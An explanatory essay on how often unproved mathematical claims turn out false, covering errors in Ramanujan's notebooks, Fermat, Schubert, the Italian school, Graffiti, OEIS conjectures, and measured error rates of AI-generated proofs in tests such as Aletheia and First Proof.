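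Hardy's student Gertrude Stanley published the first argument against the claim in 1928. She was right that c is not 0.5, but her calculation contained several mistakes, which remained even after she published a correction. She thought c was negative, which would make the simple formula Kx/√(log x), where c = 0, more accurate than Ramanujan's integral. Hardy repeated this conclusion in his lectures.

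In 1964 Daniel Shanks worked out the correct value of c and found instead that Ramanujan's integral is closer than the simple formula for all sufficiently large x. Shanks also pointed out that Stanley's mistakes invalidated her proof that Ramanujan was wrong. Ramanujan's claim was false, but its published refutation had been invalid for 36 years.

A short calculation could have raised doubts much earlier:

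| x | True number | Simple formula | Ramanujan's integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43 | 36 | 42 |
| 1,000,000 | about 216,300 | about 205,600 | about 214,100 |

Counting up to 100 takes a few minutes. The count cannot show which formula is better for very large x, but it would have given Hardy a reason to recheck the sign of c.

### The manuscript on the tau function

Ramanujan made the same kind of mistake in a manuscript on partitions and the tau function. He may have sent it to Hardy with his last letter, in January 1920. The tau function τ(n) is the coefficient of xⁿ in the infinite product x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴⋯, so τ(1) = 1, τ(2) = −24 and τ(3) = 252.

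He took several primes in turn and asked how many of the values τ(1), τ(2), …, τ(n) are not divisible by the prime. For each he gave a simple formula, then an integral that he thought was much more accurate. Moree, in *On some claims in Ramanujan's 'unpublished' manuscript*, showed that the simple formulas have the right form but that every claim about the greater accuracy of an integral is false. He did this by calculating the coefficient that corresponds to c in the sums-of-squares formula:

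| Prime | Coefficient implied by Ramanujan's integral | True coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2325 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.1501 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.3841 |
| 23 | 0.5 | 0.6083 |
| 691 | 0.0014 | 0.0006 |

Hardy thought that Ramanujan had generalized wrongly from the primes. The integral li(x) is a much better estimate of the number of primes up to x than x/log x, and Ramanujan assumed that an integral would bring the same improvement in other problems.

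Two of the claims in the manuscript contradict each other. One concerns τ(n) and the prime 3, and the other concerns λ(n), the number of partitions of n with no part divisible by 9. Ramanujan proved that the count for λ up to x equals the count for τ up to 3x + 1. He then gave integrals of the same form for both counts. But log 3x exceeds log x by log 3, which changes the second coefficient, so the integrals cannot both be as accurate as he believed. A reader could have found this contradiction without knowing either true coefficient.

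Moree also found that Ramanujan had left out one factor in the calculation for the prime 23, an ordinary slip that made the constant in his simple formula about 4% too small.

Stanley's 1928 paper also contained errors in its treatment of the prime 5. She used an exponent of 5/4 instead of 3/4, and a wrong sign invalidated the conclusion in her last two sentences. Nobody corrected these errors until Moree did, more than 70 years later.

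The delay was long partly because the manuscript was hard to access. Hardy had meant to publish it but printed only parts, then passed his Ramanujan papers to Watson in 1928. The complete text, with proofs and commentary, did not become generally available until around 2000.

### Two false identities that led to new theorems

Page 336 of the volume containing the lost notebook has two formulas that cannot be true as written, because each contains a series that does not converge. In one of them, the terms shrink no faster than a multiple of 1/√n, which is too slow for the series to have a finite sum. The sum 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … exceeds 198 after 10,000 terms and grows without limit, while the other side of the formula is finite.

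Finding the fault was much easier than working out what Ramanujan had meant. *Ramanujan's Lost Notebook Part IV* (Andrews and Berndt, 2013) describes four attempts to make sense of the claims, each starting from a different part of mathematics.

In *New pathways and connections in Number Theory and Analysis*, Berndt, Dixit, Arindam Roy and Zaharescu took one of the two formulas, kept the series on the right-hand side, which converges, and worked out its sum. The correct answer is far longer than Ramanujan's. It splits into one sum over whole numbers below x and another over the rest, although in one special case the two combine into a single series.

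The right-hand side resembles a series that mathematicians use to study the divisor problem, which asks how accurately a simple formula can predict the total number of divisors of the whole numbers up to x. The four researchers think Ramanujan may have been working on a more general version of this problem. By following the resemblance, they extended the Voronoï summation formula, an important tool in this field, and proved several other new results. They would have had no reason to look for these theorems if they had only marked the formula as false.

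### Formulas that only looked false

Ramanujan's notation can make a true formula look false, as it did with Σ1/x. On page 335 he uses [x], which normally means the largest whole number not greater than x, so [3] and [3.7] are both 3. But when x is a whole number, he defines [x] as x − ½, so [3] is 2.5.

Ramanujan's definition of [x] takes the halfway value at whole numbers, which suits his formulas. The ordinary [x] jumps from 2 to 3 at x = 3, but the infinite series on the other side of his equation takes the halfway value there. A reader who missed his definition would therefore find that the formula failed whenever x was a whole number. Andrews and Berndt replaced the symbol with a new one to prevent this.

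A similar convention probably explains a formula in Ramanujan's first letter. If d(n) is the number of divisors of n, he wrote that

d(1) + d(2) + … + d(n) = n log n + (2γ − 1)n + ½d(n)

where γ is Euler's constant. At n = 100 the left side is 482 and the right side is about 480.5. The two sides are not equal, and for some large n the difference is much greater than d(n). Hardy thought it unlikely that Ramanujan was making a claim about the size of the error. In this kind of work, the last term of a sum often counts only half, and the ½d(n) was probably a reminder of that.

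Entry 10 in Chapter 3 is the deep result for which Ramanujan sketched an invalid proof. It concerns the sum of e^(−x) xᵏ φ(k)/k! over all whole numbers k ≥ 0, where φ is a smooth function that does not grow too quickly. For large x, the sum is close to φ(x) + ½xφ″(x), and further terms improve the estimate. If φ is the square root and x = 100, the first term gives 10 and the second reduces the estimate to 9.9875.

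Some errors are trivial to correct. On page 332, Ramanujan left the term ¼ out of an otherwise correct formula. Evaluating both sides for a single set of values would have shown that they differed by exactly ¼.

### What exposed each error

| False claim | Made | Refuted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prime formula is almost exact | 1913 | 1914 | Existing theory, which Littlewood extended |
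| The nearest-integer formula | 1913 | By 1917 | Work on a provable formula |
| The error in the two-squares integral | 1913 | 1964 | Theory, then a second checker |
| Hardy's view that the simple two-squares formula is better | By 1940 | 1964 | A second checker |
| The tau integrals | About 1920 | After 2000 | A second checker |
| Entry 29 | By 1914 | By 1985 | Computation |
| The formulas on page 336 | By 1920 | By 2013 | Existing theory |

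Checking a claim against existing theory was the quickest way to catch an error, but it required a reader who knew the theory. Hardy and Littlewood were experts on the zeta function, and in 1914 Littlewood proved a result about the difference between li(x) and the number of primes that contradicts Ramanujan's claim. The page 336 formulas could not be checked this way while they sat unread among Watson's papers.

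Attempts at a proof exposed errors less reliably. The search for a provable formula showed how much the nearest-integer claim had left out. But mathematicians also failed for years to prove the formulas on page 335, which turned out to be true. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence against a claim unless it also shows where the claim goes wrong.

The two-squares and tau cases show why a published correction also needs checking. Stanley's main conclusion was right, so readers had no obvious reason to check her working. Shanks and Moree found the mistakes because they recalculated the constants instead of relying on hers. Confirmations can also be wrong, as when Bertelsen arrived at the same incorrect prime count as Meissel.

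### Why the errors cluster in analytic number theory

Berndt writes that most of Ramanujan's mistakes are in analytic number theory, as quoted in a reply to StanOverflow's 2017 question on MathOverflow. This field uses calculus and complex functions to study whole numbers, and many of its results describe how a quantity behaves as a variable becomes very large. Berndt adds that Ramanujan thought his approximations were considerably more accurate than they were.

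In his lectures, Hardy quoted 15 results from Ramanujan's letters that he considered fairly representative, and they fit this pattern. Thirteen are exact formulas, all of which other mathematicians have verified. The other two, the nearest-integer and two-squares claims, are faulty. Hardy chose the sample himself, so these numbers do not give an error rate for either kind of claim.

The manuscripts published with the lost notebook contain more examples. Andrews and Berndt found several errors in two rough papers on sums involving primes, which they think Ramanujan wrote before he left India. One exception to the pattern is an incorrect partial fraction expansion in a manuscript on infinite series. Such an expansion splits a complicated function into simple pieces.

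Ramanujan's work on primes was not all wrong. Hardy thought almost none of it had permanent value, but he did not discuss everything that Andrews and Berndt later examined. They found that Ramanujan had discovered Dickman's function, which describes how often a large number has only small prime factors, at least ten years before Karl Dickman published it in 1930.

The false claims cluster partly because Ramanujan lacked the theory the subject depends on. Exact formulas are also easier to test numerically than claims that an approximation's error stays small forever, because every calculation stops at some value of x, while such a claim covers all larger values too.

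Hardy's reaction to the first letter reflects this difference, although he did not put it that way. He could not prove some of the exact formulas, but decided that they must be true because "no one would have had the imagination to invent them". He was right about those formulas, but he would have been wrong to apply the same reasoning to the prime formula, which was just as imaginative but false.

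### What numerical tests could not have shown

The table of primes is enough to refute Ramanujan's claim that the error is at most 1 or 2 up to 100 million. Refuting his broader claim, that the error stays below some fixed limit, requires a proof, because any error found in a table is compatible with a higher limit. An error of 228, for example, is compatible with a limit of 1,000.

His formula also implies that li(x) is larger than the number of primes up to x once x is large enough. Gauss and others had thought this very likely, and every entry in the table supports it. Littlewood disproved it by showing that the number of primes rises above li(x) and falls below it again infinitely often. His proof did not show where this first happens. Stanley Skewes later gave an upper limit of 10^(10^(10^34)), which Hardy thought was the largest number that had ever served a definite purpose in mathematics.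 By 2000 other mathematicians had found that the number of primes exceeds li(x) for some x near 10^316, which is still far too large to reach by counting primes.

Numerical evidence can also count against a true claim. Ramanujan stated that τ(n) is divisible by 691 for almost all n, meaning that the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as n grows. As Moree notes, he had checked the values up to n = 5,000 and found only three divisible by 691, at n = 1,381, 2,762 and 4,143, so more than 99.9% of the cases he tested were exceptions.

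Watson nevertheless proved in 1935 that Ramanujan was right. The share of exceptions shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(log x)^(1/690). For it to fall to one half, log x would have to be about 2^690, so x would have more than 10^207 digits.

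## How did other large collections of unproved claims fare?

Ramanujan's notebooks are unusual in having an error count, since most large collections of unproved claims have never been checked entry by entry. The error rate in other tested collections can be far higher than Ramanujan's roughly 0.3%. It was at least 20% for one set of computer-generated conjectures.

| Collection | Size | Found false | Time to check |
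|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's claims | No agreed count | One well-known claim | 1729 to 1994 |
| Schubert's counts of figures | No count | No count | Over a century |
| Italian school of geometry | No count | No count, but several by Severi | About 50 years |
| Finite simple groups | One theorem, over 10,000 pages | None, but the proof had a large gap | 21 years from the announcement |
| Graffiti | Over 700 conjectures by 1995 | Over 40 of about 200 tested | Still going on |
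| Ramanujan Machine | No count | No count | Still going on |
| OEIS Open | 492 conjectures | 24 of the 100 costliest results | About a third settled by August 2026 |

### Fermat's letters and margins

Pierre de Fermat, a French judge who died in 1665, published almost none of his mathematics. He announced results in letters, often as challenges, and wrote others in the margins of his copy of Diophantus's *Arithmetica*, an ancient Greek book of number problems. His son published 48 of the marginal notes in 1670. The letters repeat some of these results and add others, so the total number depends on how they are counted.

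In 1729 Christian Goldbach asked Leonhard Euler about Fermat's claim that 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime for every n. The claim holds for n = 0 to 4, which give the primes 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537. In 1732 Euler announced that it fails for n = 5, because 4,294,967,297 equals 641 × 6,700,417.

Someone dividing 2^32 + 1 by each prime in turn would reach its factor 641 at the 116th attempt. Euler later proved that every prime factor of this number has the form 64k + 1. The first primes of that form are 193, 257, 449, 577 and 641, so the fifth division refutes Fermat's claim that the number is prime. Fermat had used a similar shortcut in 1640 to find that 223 divides 2^37 − 1, so he could have done the same here. He had told correspondents that he lacked a proof.

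| Fermat's claim | Stated | Settled | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(2^n) + 1 is always prime | 1640 | 1732, by Euler | False |
| A prime p always divides a^p − a | 1640 | 1736, by Euler | True |
| Every prime of the form 4k + 1 is a sum of two squares | 1640 | 1749, by Euler | True |
| Every whole number is a sum of at most four squares | 1630s | 1770, by Lagrange | True |
| xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n > 2 | About 1637 | 1994, by Wiles | True |

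The last of these, Fermat's Last Theorem, took more than 350 years to prove, although it is as easy to state as the others. Fermat wrote that he had a proof, but few mathematicians believe it worked. Wiles needed twentieth-century mathematics to prove the theorem.

### Schubert's counts

Hermann Schubert, a German schoolteacher, published a book in 1879 on counting geometric figures that meet given conditions. His method relied on conservation of number, a principle he could not prove in general. It states that the count stays the same when the given figures move into a special position, provided the count stays finite and includes repeated and imaginary solutions.

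For example, to count the straight lines in space that meet four given lines, we can move the given lines until the first two cross at a point P and the other two cross at a point Q. A line that meets the first two must either pass through P or lie in the plane they span, and the same holds for the other two and Q. One line passes through both points and one lies in both planes, so the answer is two. The principle extends this answer to four lines in general position.

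Arguments that count geometric figures can go wrong when they include degenerate ones. In 1848 Jakob Steiner claimed that 7,776 conics (ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas) touch five given conics. His calculation wrongly included straight lines counted twice, which satisfy the equations for touching any conic. Michel Chasles gave the right number, 3,264, in 1864.

Schubert applied his principle to much harder cases. He calculated that 5,819,539,783,680 twisted cubics, a kind of curve in space, touch twelve given quadric surfaces. Justifying his methods was number 15 on David Hilbert's 1900 list of 23 problems. Bartel van der Waerden and others built the missing theory over the following decades. In 1987, 108 years after Schubert's book appeared, Steven Kleiman, Stein Arild Strømme and Sebastià Xambó published a verification that his number of twisted cubics was exactly right.

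The most famous numbers have survived, but these were the ones later geometers most wanted to check, so their survival does not establish an error rate for the whole book.

### The Italian school

From about 1885 to 1935, Italian geometers led the study of algebraic surfaces, which are defined by polynomial equations. The leading figures were Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi. Unlike Fermat, they published proofs that other mathematicians accepted. But the proofs often depended on what they thought happened in a "general" case, and they didn't define "general" precisely.

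In 1921 Severi published a flawed proof that all plane curves that have a given degree and number of simple crossings, and do not break into separate curves, belong to a single connected family. The claim was true, and Joe Harris proved it in 1986. In 1946 Severi wrongly claimed that a surface of degree 6 has at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface looks like two cones meeting at their tips. Fabrizio Catanese and Giuseppe Ceresa constructed such surfaces with up to 64 nodes in 1982, and Wolf Barth constructed one with 65 in 1996.

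Oscar Zariski, who had trained in Rome, lost confidence in the Italian school's proofs while writing a survey of its algebraic geometry, published in 1935. He, van der Waerden and André Weil then rebuilt the foundations using algebra. Much of the Italian work survived, including the outline of the classification of surfaces, which Kunihiko Kodaira proved again by modern methods in the 1960s. Nobody has an error rate for the school, partly because its definitions were so loose that some claims are true under one reading and false under another.

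The Italian errors were more dangerous than Ramanujan's because readers did not know that the results needed checking, whereas readers of Ramanujan's notebooks could see that the proofs were missing.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification theorem sorts all finite simple groups into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, which fills more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles.

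In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work on classifying the finite simple groups, announced that the proof was complete. He believed that Geoffrey Mason had dealt with the quasithin groups, one of the main cases. Mason had written a manuscript of about 800 pages, but it was unfinished and he never published it. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a new proof of this case in 2004, in two volumes totaling about 1,200 pages.

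The list was correct, so the results that mathematicians had based on it held. But for 21 years those results depended on an argument that nobody could read in full. The gap lasted partly because very few people could fill it. Many of the specialists had moved to other subjects after the announcement, so fewer people were left to check the proof.

### Jaffe and Quinn against Thurston

Arthur Jaffe, a mathematical physicist, and Frank Quinn, a topologist, used histories like these in a 1993 essay, *Theoretical mathematics*. Physicists working on string theory had begun to announce mathematical results without proofs. Jaffe and Quinn compared this work to theoretical physics and proof to experiment. They thought speculation valuable, but only if readers could tell it apart from established results.

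The first part of their argument is that if a field accepts announcements as theorems, later researchers cannot tell which results they can rely on, and eventually someone has to go back and separate the reliable ones from the rest. The Italian school was one of their examples.

Jaffe and Quinn also argued that whoever announces a result gets most of the credit, so the person who later proves it may spend years on the proof and seem only to have filled in details. Young mathematicians then avoid the area, and the proof may never appear. Jaffe and Quinn wanted authors to label conjectures as conjectures, and the community to reserve a large share of the credit for those who prove them.

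"Theoretical Mathematics", a 1993 paper by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, included William Thurston among its examples. In the 1970s, Thurston had announced a theorem about the geometry of a large class of three-dimensional spaces. Jaffe and Quinn complained that he had not published a full proof and that his claim had become an obstacle to others.

In his 1994 reply, *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston described his early work on foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. He had proved theorems quickly and published them in the usual form, and within a few years most people had left the field. Some thought he was finishing it off, and his papers did not convey the way of thinking behind them. When he moved to three-dimensional spaces, he therefore spent his time on lecture notes, teaching and conversation so that others could understand the subject and prove their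 own results, and he was content for them to take credit. He thought the purpose of mathematics was human understanding and that its reliability came mainly from a community of people who understood the ideas.

Jaffe and Quinn, like Thurston, were describing someone who works faster than others can follow. Jaffe and Quinn proposed controlling what enters the literature as a theorem, while Thurston proposed training more people who could check it. The quasithin gap supports both proposals, because readers would have known from a clear label that a case was missing, but only a specialist could have supplied the proof.

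Thurston's approach worked well for his own claims. Other mathematicians published proofs of the theorem he had announced, and Grigori Perelman proved Thurston's much broader geometrization conjecture in papers posted in 2002 and 2003. Several teams took about three years to check Perelman's argument.

An unproved claim can also expose an error in work that was meant to be rigorous. In 1991 Philip Candelas and three other physicists used string theory to predict that a certain six-dimensional space contains 317,206,375 curves of a particular kind of degree 3. The mathematicians Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme had calculated 2,682,549,425 by computer. They then found a mistake in their program, and the corrected answer matched the physicists' prediction.

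### Graffiti

Computers can produce conjectures without anyone intending to prove them. Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, makes conjectures about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of the pairs. According to *Adaptive Monte Carlo Search for Conjecture Refutation in Graph Theory* (2023), it looks for inequalities between numerical properties of graphs, such as I ≤ J or I ≤ J + K. It proposes an inequality if no graph in its database is a counterexample.

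Early versions of Fajtlowicz's program produced far too many conjectures, which *Artificial intelligence and machine learning generated conjectures with TxGraffiti* (2024) calls the "Sorcerer's Apprentice Problem". Fajtlowicz added a filter that keeps a new inequality only if it adds information about at least one graph in the database. For example, if the existing conjectures imply that some property of a graph is at most 10, a new conjecture that lowers the limit to 8 is kept. One that gives a limit of 12 is rejected unless it improves the limit for another graph in the database. The filter removes uninformative conjectures but does not test whether the remaining ones are true for graphs outside the database.

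By 1995 Graffiti had made more than 700 conjectures. Tony Brewster, Michael Dinneen and Vance Faber tested about 200 of them on every graph with ten or fewer points, around 12 million graphs, and found counterexamples to more than 40. At least 20% of the tested conjectures were therefore false. The proportion may have been much higher, because the test did not cover larger graphs.

The computer program Graffiti has produced thousands of conjectures, according to *Automated conjecturing with TxGraffiti* (2024), but nobody has a complete tally of their outcomes. Some remained open for decades. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that an AI agent from Google DeepMind proved one that Graffiti made in 1996.

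Researchers are also working through the list from Graffiti.pc, a successor by Ermelinda DeLaViña. *Three Graffiti.pc Conjectures on Largest Induced Trees* (2026) proves numbers 141, 142 and 143, and *Lean-Certified Infinite Counterexamples to Written on the Wall II Conjecture 194* (2026) refutes number 194 with an infinite family of graphs. *h1* (2026), on an AI theorem prover, reports proofs of corrected versions of numbers 100 and 314. These results do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many other conjectures people tried and failed to settle.

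### The Ramanujan Machine

A team at the Technion in Israel built the Ramanujan Machine to find formulas for constants such as π and e, and described it in *Nature* in 2021. Many of its formulas are continued fractions, in which each denominator contains another fraction. One of them is

e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …)))

Cutting off the right-hand side after one, two, three and four whole numbers gives 4, 3.8, 3.7857 and 3.7845. The left-hand side is about 3.7844.

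In one of its methods, the program calculates a long list of simple expressions in the constant and another long list of continued fractions, then looks for values that agree. If each list has a million entries spread over a similar range, there are 10^12 pairs, and about 100 would agree to ten decimal places by chance. The program therefore recalculates each match to many more places. At 50 places, the expected number of chance matches falls to about 10^−38.

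These conjectures resemble Ramanujan's exact formulas, which were the most reliable part of his work. Other mathematicians soon proved several of them, and some followed from older theorems. But the team did not publish a fixed list with the status of every entry, so there is no error rate to compare with Ramanujan's.

### Conjectures about integer sequences

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) is a database of number sequences, with facts and conjectures about them. People propose most of the conjectures, typically after a computer has calculated many terms.

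*Prove or Disprove* (Stephan, 2004) lists over 100 conjectures that Stephan found by scanning the database with computer programs and tested only numerically. Readers proved most of them within about four months. At least three needed a small correction, such as adding a missing + 1, and at least one was false. The false conjecture gave a formula for the whole numbers whose square roots have a certain kind of continued fraction. The formula is right for the first 22 such numbers but misses 48,862.

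Easy conjectures probably helped. Ekhad, Yang and Zeilberger (2017), in *Automated Proofs of Many Conjectured Recurrences in the OEIS*, warn that some conjectures in the database are already theorems and that a computer can prove others routinely. (Ekhad is the name that Doron Zeilberger gives his computer.)

In a much larger test in 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues began with 2,649 open conjectures from the OEIS and asked the AI model Gemini to choose 500 that were interesting but not famous. They dropped eight for technical reasons, and an AI agent translated the other 492 into Lean. Their proving agent had to confirm the first few terms of each sequence before trying the conjecture. They reported 44 proofs whose statements passed a manual review.

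In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same 492 formal statements to general-purpose AI models. The models could prove either a conjecture or its negation, so false conjectures could still be solved. They had no internet access and a spending limit for each conjecture. A separate program then ran every proof through Lean's kernel and confirmed that the model had not changed the statement or added an axiom.

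| System | Conjectures tried | Limit for each | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 492 | $50 | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 492 | $50 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 | $50 | 30% (147) |
| Claude Fable 5 | Random 100 | $200 | 44% |

The models settled 160 of the 492 conjectures across all the experiments. Those that Claude Opus 4.8 settled cost $10 each on average. The share settled rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, so the remaining conjectures quickly become expensive to settle.

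The paper gives the full split between proofs and refutations only in a chart, but it lists the 100 most costly results, of which 76 are proofs and 24 are refutations. The random sample of 100 conjectures, which also includes cheap results, appears to be much more evenly split. If the whole set follows the same pattern, most of the cheapest results are refutations.

Some of the counterexamples are very large. Zhi-Wei Sun, who proposed 37% of the 492 conjectures, suggested in 2018 that every whole number above 1 is the sum of two squares and two numbers from the list 1, 3, 10, 35, 126 and so on. This fails at 800,322,180, and a search that checked each number in order would find about 800 million successes first. Only 16 numbers on the list are small enough to use, which gives 136 pairs. Subtracting the sum of any of these pairs from 800,322,180 leaves a number that is not a sum of two squares.

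Two other conjectures, both by Amiram Eldar and Thomas Ordowski, fail at the same number, 283,686,649. It is the square of 16,843, a prime with a rare property that seldom comes up in ordinary tests, so a single oversight can lead to several false claims.

A refutation can also leave much of a conjecture unrefuted. Sun conjectured that a count is never zero, and that it equals 1 only for numbers of one form. The value at 69,383 refutes the second claim but not the first. Counting the whole conjecture as false is stricter than Berndt was with Ramanujan's notebooks.

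### When the formal statement was wrong

Adamczewski did not check whether the 492 formal statements matched the original conjectures. OEIS contributors quickly found mismatches when he presented the results to them in the discussion *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026). Antti Karttunen pointed out that the refutation of one of his conjectures was invalid because two sequences were mixed up in the formal version. Another conjecture was about positive whole numbers, but the formal version included 0, and the AI refuted it at 0.

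Adamczewski advised contributors to be sceptical of any result that cost less than $5, since a badly translated conjecture is often easy to settle. The rule is useful but misses some cases listed in the paper, such as a $6 refutation of Karttunen's conjecture and a $10 proof about the number of regions that overlapping pentagrams can form. The formal statement of the pentagram problem included the answer in the definition, so the proof involves no geometry. A $3 proof, which the rule would catch, is empty for a similar reason.

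These three cases reduce the list's totals from 76 true and 24 false to 74 true and 23 false. If the other statements are faithful, at least 74 of the 492 conjectures are true and at least 23 are false. The error rate is therefore between 5% and 85%, depending on how many of the conjectures outside the list are false. Even 5% is more than ten times Ramanujan's error rate.

The share that AI can settle also depends on who chooses the problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used 68 open problems that Bloom had selected for interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, the best of five models scored 3%. These figures don't measure AI systems' record on proofs in general, because here the kernel had already rejected the invalid ones.

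### Why history remembers Ramanujan

Ramanujan's collection is not a random example. He had reportedly written to two other Cambridge mathematicians, H. F. Baker and E. W. Hobson, before Hardy, and neither helped him. Hardy took him seriously because the formulas in his letter looked right. If half of them had been wrong, Hardy would probably have put the letter aside, and nobody would have spent 20 years on the notebooks.

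A calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 unknown people each send a mathematician a long list of unproved claims. Ten of them are right 99% of the time, and the other 990 are right half the time. The mathematician checks ten claims from each list and keeps reading only if all ten are true. About nine of the accurate people pass, along with about one of the others by luck. On average, 94% of the claims from those who pass are correct, compared with 50% for all 1,000 people. A historian who studied only the lists that someone had checked in full would conclude that unproved claims are usually true.

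Well-known failures are also an unrepresentative sample. Historians discuss the Italian school partly because its collapse was dramatic, and a field whose members quietly repaired a moderate number of errors would attract less attention. Famous cases can therefore show how errors arise and how long they last, but not how common they are.

The test of Graffiti and the OEIS study come closer to measuring that, because the conjectures were listed before anyone knew which would hold. They also depend on selection, since Fajtlowicz's filter removed conjectures that added nothing new and Gemini picked fewer than a fifth of the OEIS conjectures it saw. But neither the filter nor Gemini could select for truth as Hardy did when he decided whose letter to answer.

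## How often are the proofs that AI systems produce correct?

Companies mostly announce successes, so the public sees only a sample of what AI systems try to prove. An error rate has to come from tests in which people grade the failures as well as the successes. In the tests held before autumn 2026, more than half of the graded answers failed. In the latest test, in October 2026, the best system solved nine of ten research problems and the weakest solved none.

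### Aletheia and 700 open problems

In early December 2025, Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems listed 700 of them as open. Google DeepMind spent a week running Aletheia, a research agent built on its model Gemini Deep Think, on all 700. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and a companion paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), explains how the agent works. One part writes a solution, a second looks for errors and a third revises the text, and they repeat this until the second approves a solution or the attempts run out. They work in ordinary mathematical prose, not in Lean.

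Aletheia returned 212 answers as potentially correct. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, sorted these quickly and kept 27 for closer study. Specialists then vetted the 27, and asked outside experts when a proof was right but might not be new. The graders set aside 12 of the 212 as ambiguous, which left 200:

| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
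| Correct, but only for an unintended reading | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The 50 answers in the middle row often came from ambiguous terms. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but Aletheia did not have the explanation. For example, a convolution combines two sequences by multiplying pairs of terms and adding the products. One kind uses the pairs whose positions add up to n, and another uses the pairs whose positions multiply to n. For n = 6, the first kind uses positions such as 2 and 4, and the second uses positions such as 2 and 3. A theorem about one kind may be trivial or false for the other.

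Sometimes the flaw was in the problem statement. Aletheia found a correct and nontrivial solution to problem 75 as the site stated it, but the site had accurately copied flawed wording from one of Erdős's papers.

Only five of the 13 successes seemed to be new, and three of those solved just part of a problem. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the five would make a research paper by itself. In three other cases Aletheia worked out a solution that already existed, and in the remaining five it found the published solution. The number of apparently new results fell from nine to five as the team searched the literature, and *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* lists only four.

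Dividing 13 by 700 gives 1.9%, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating this as a success rate for proofs. The 13 include solutions that Aletheia looked up, and some of the 700 problems were not really open.

The 68.5% error rate covers only answers that had passed Aletheia's own check. Nobody graded its attempts at the other 488 problems. The error rate without that check was probably higher.

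Aletheia did much better on easier material. On PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the questions, and more than 82% of its answers were correct. On 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, it answered 29 and scored 98.3% on those. An error rate measured on exercises is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on open problems, even for the same system.

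### First Proof, February 2026

The First Proof project uses problems whose answers mathematicians know but have not published. The organisers therefore know that each problem has a reasonably short proof, which avoids the main difficulty with the Erdős problems.

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas, minor theorems used as steps towards larger ones, and published their own proofs nine days later. *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) reports that AI models produced confident proofs of all ten when the organisers tested them. Only two were correct, and a nearly identical proof of one of those already existed. The models included ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, according to an organiser's account in Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*.

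Other people also sent in attempts, but the organisers did not grade them. OpenAI first said that six of its ten solutions had a high chance of being correct, then lowered this to at least five after experts found an error in one it had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. For some problems, people picked the best of several OpenAI attempts, according to OpenAI's *first proof submissions*. Aletheia did about as well. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that a majority of assessors accepted six of its solutions.

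Daniel Litt, a mathematician at Toronto, estimated that the models had together solved "maybe eight" of the ten problems, but he says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that they also produced thousands of pages of garbage. A combined score counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so it is useful only to someone who can tell which one is.

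### First Proof, June 2026

For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists to referee the answers (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each system had 24 hours to answer ten new problems without human help. The editors replaced the systems' names with animal names, and two or three referees read each answer.

An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An answer with a gap could pass only if the referees were so sure a specialist could fill it that they would not need to see the correction. Referees could not fail a mathematically correct answer for poor writing or missing citations.

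| System | Answers | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro is a single OpenAI model. The other three are harnesses, meaning programs that call such models many times and combine the results. ProofCouncil returned nothing for one problem because of a technical fault.

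Of the 39 answers, 17 passed and 56% failed. Excluding Momus, which had software trouble during its run, the failure rate was 45%. If only the five essentially flawless answers counted as passes, the failure rate for all four systems would rise to 87%, but many of the additional failures would be mathematically correct proofs.

The choice of problems also affects the rate. Before settling on the ten, the organisers tested several less capable models on them, with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any. The batch was therefore harder for AI than a random sample of short research problems.

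How hard a problem was for people did not reliably predict how hard it was for AI. The mathematicians who wrote problem 8, on matroids, thought an advanced graduate student could solve it. They gave an advanced AI system a 40–50% chance of completing the hardest step, but no answer passed. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four to five months on problem 6, on lattices, but two of the three systems that returned an answer solved it. On problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, ProofCouncil found a new argument that established a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human proof did.

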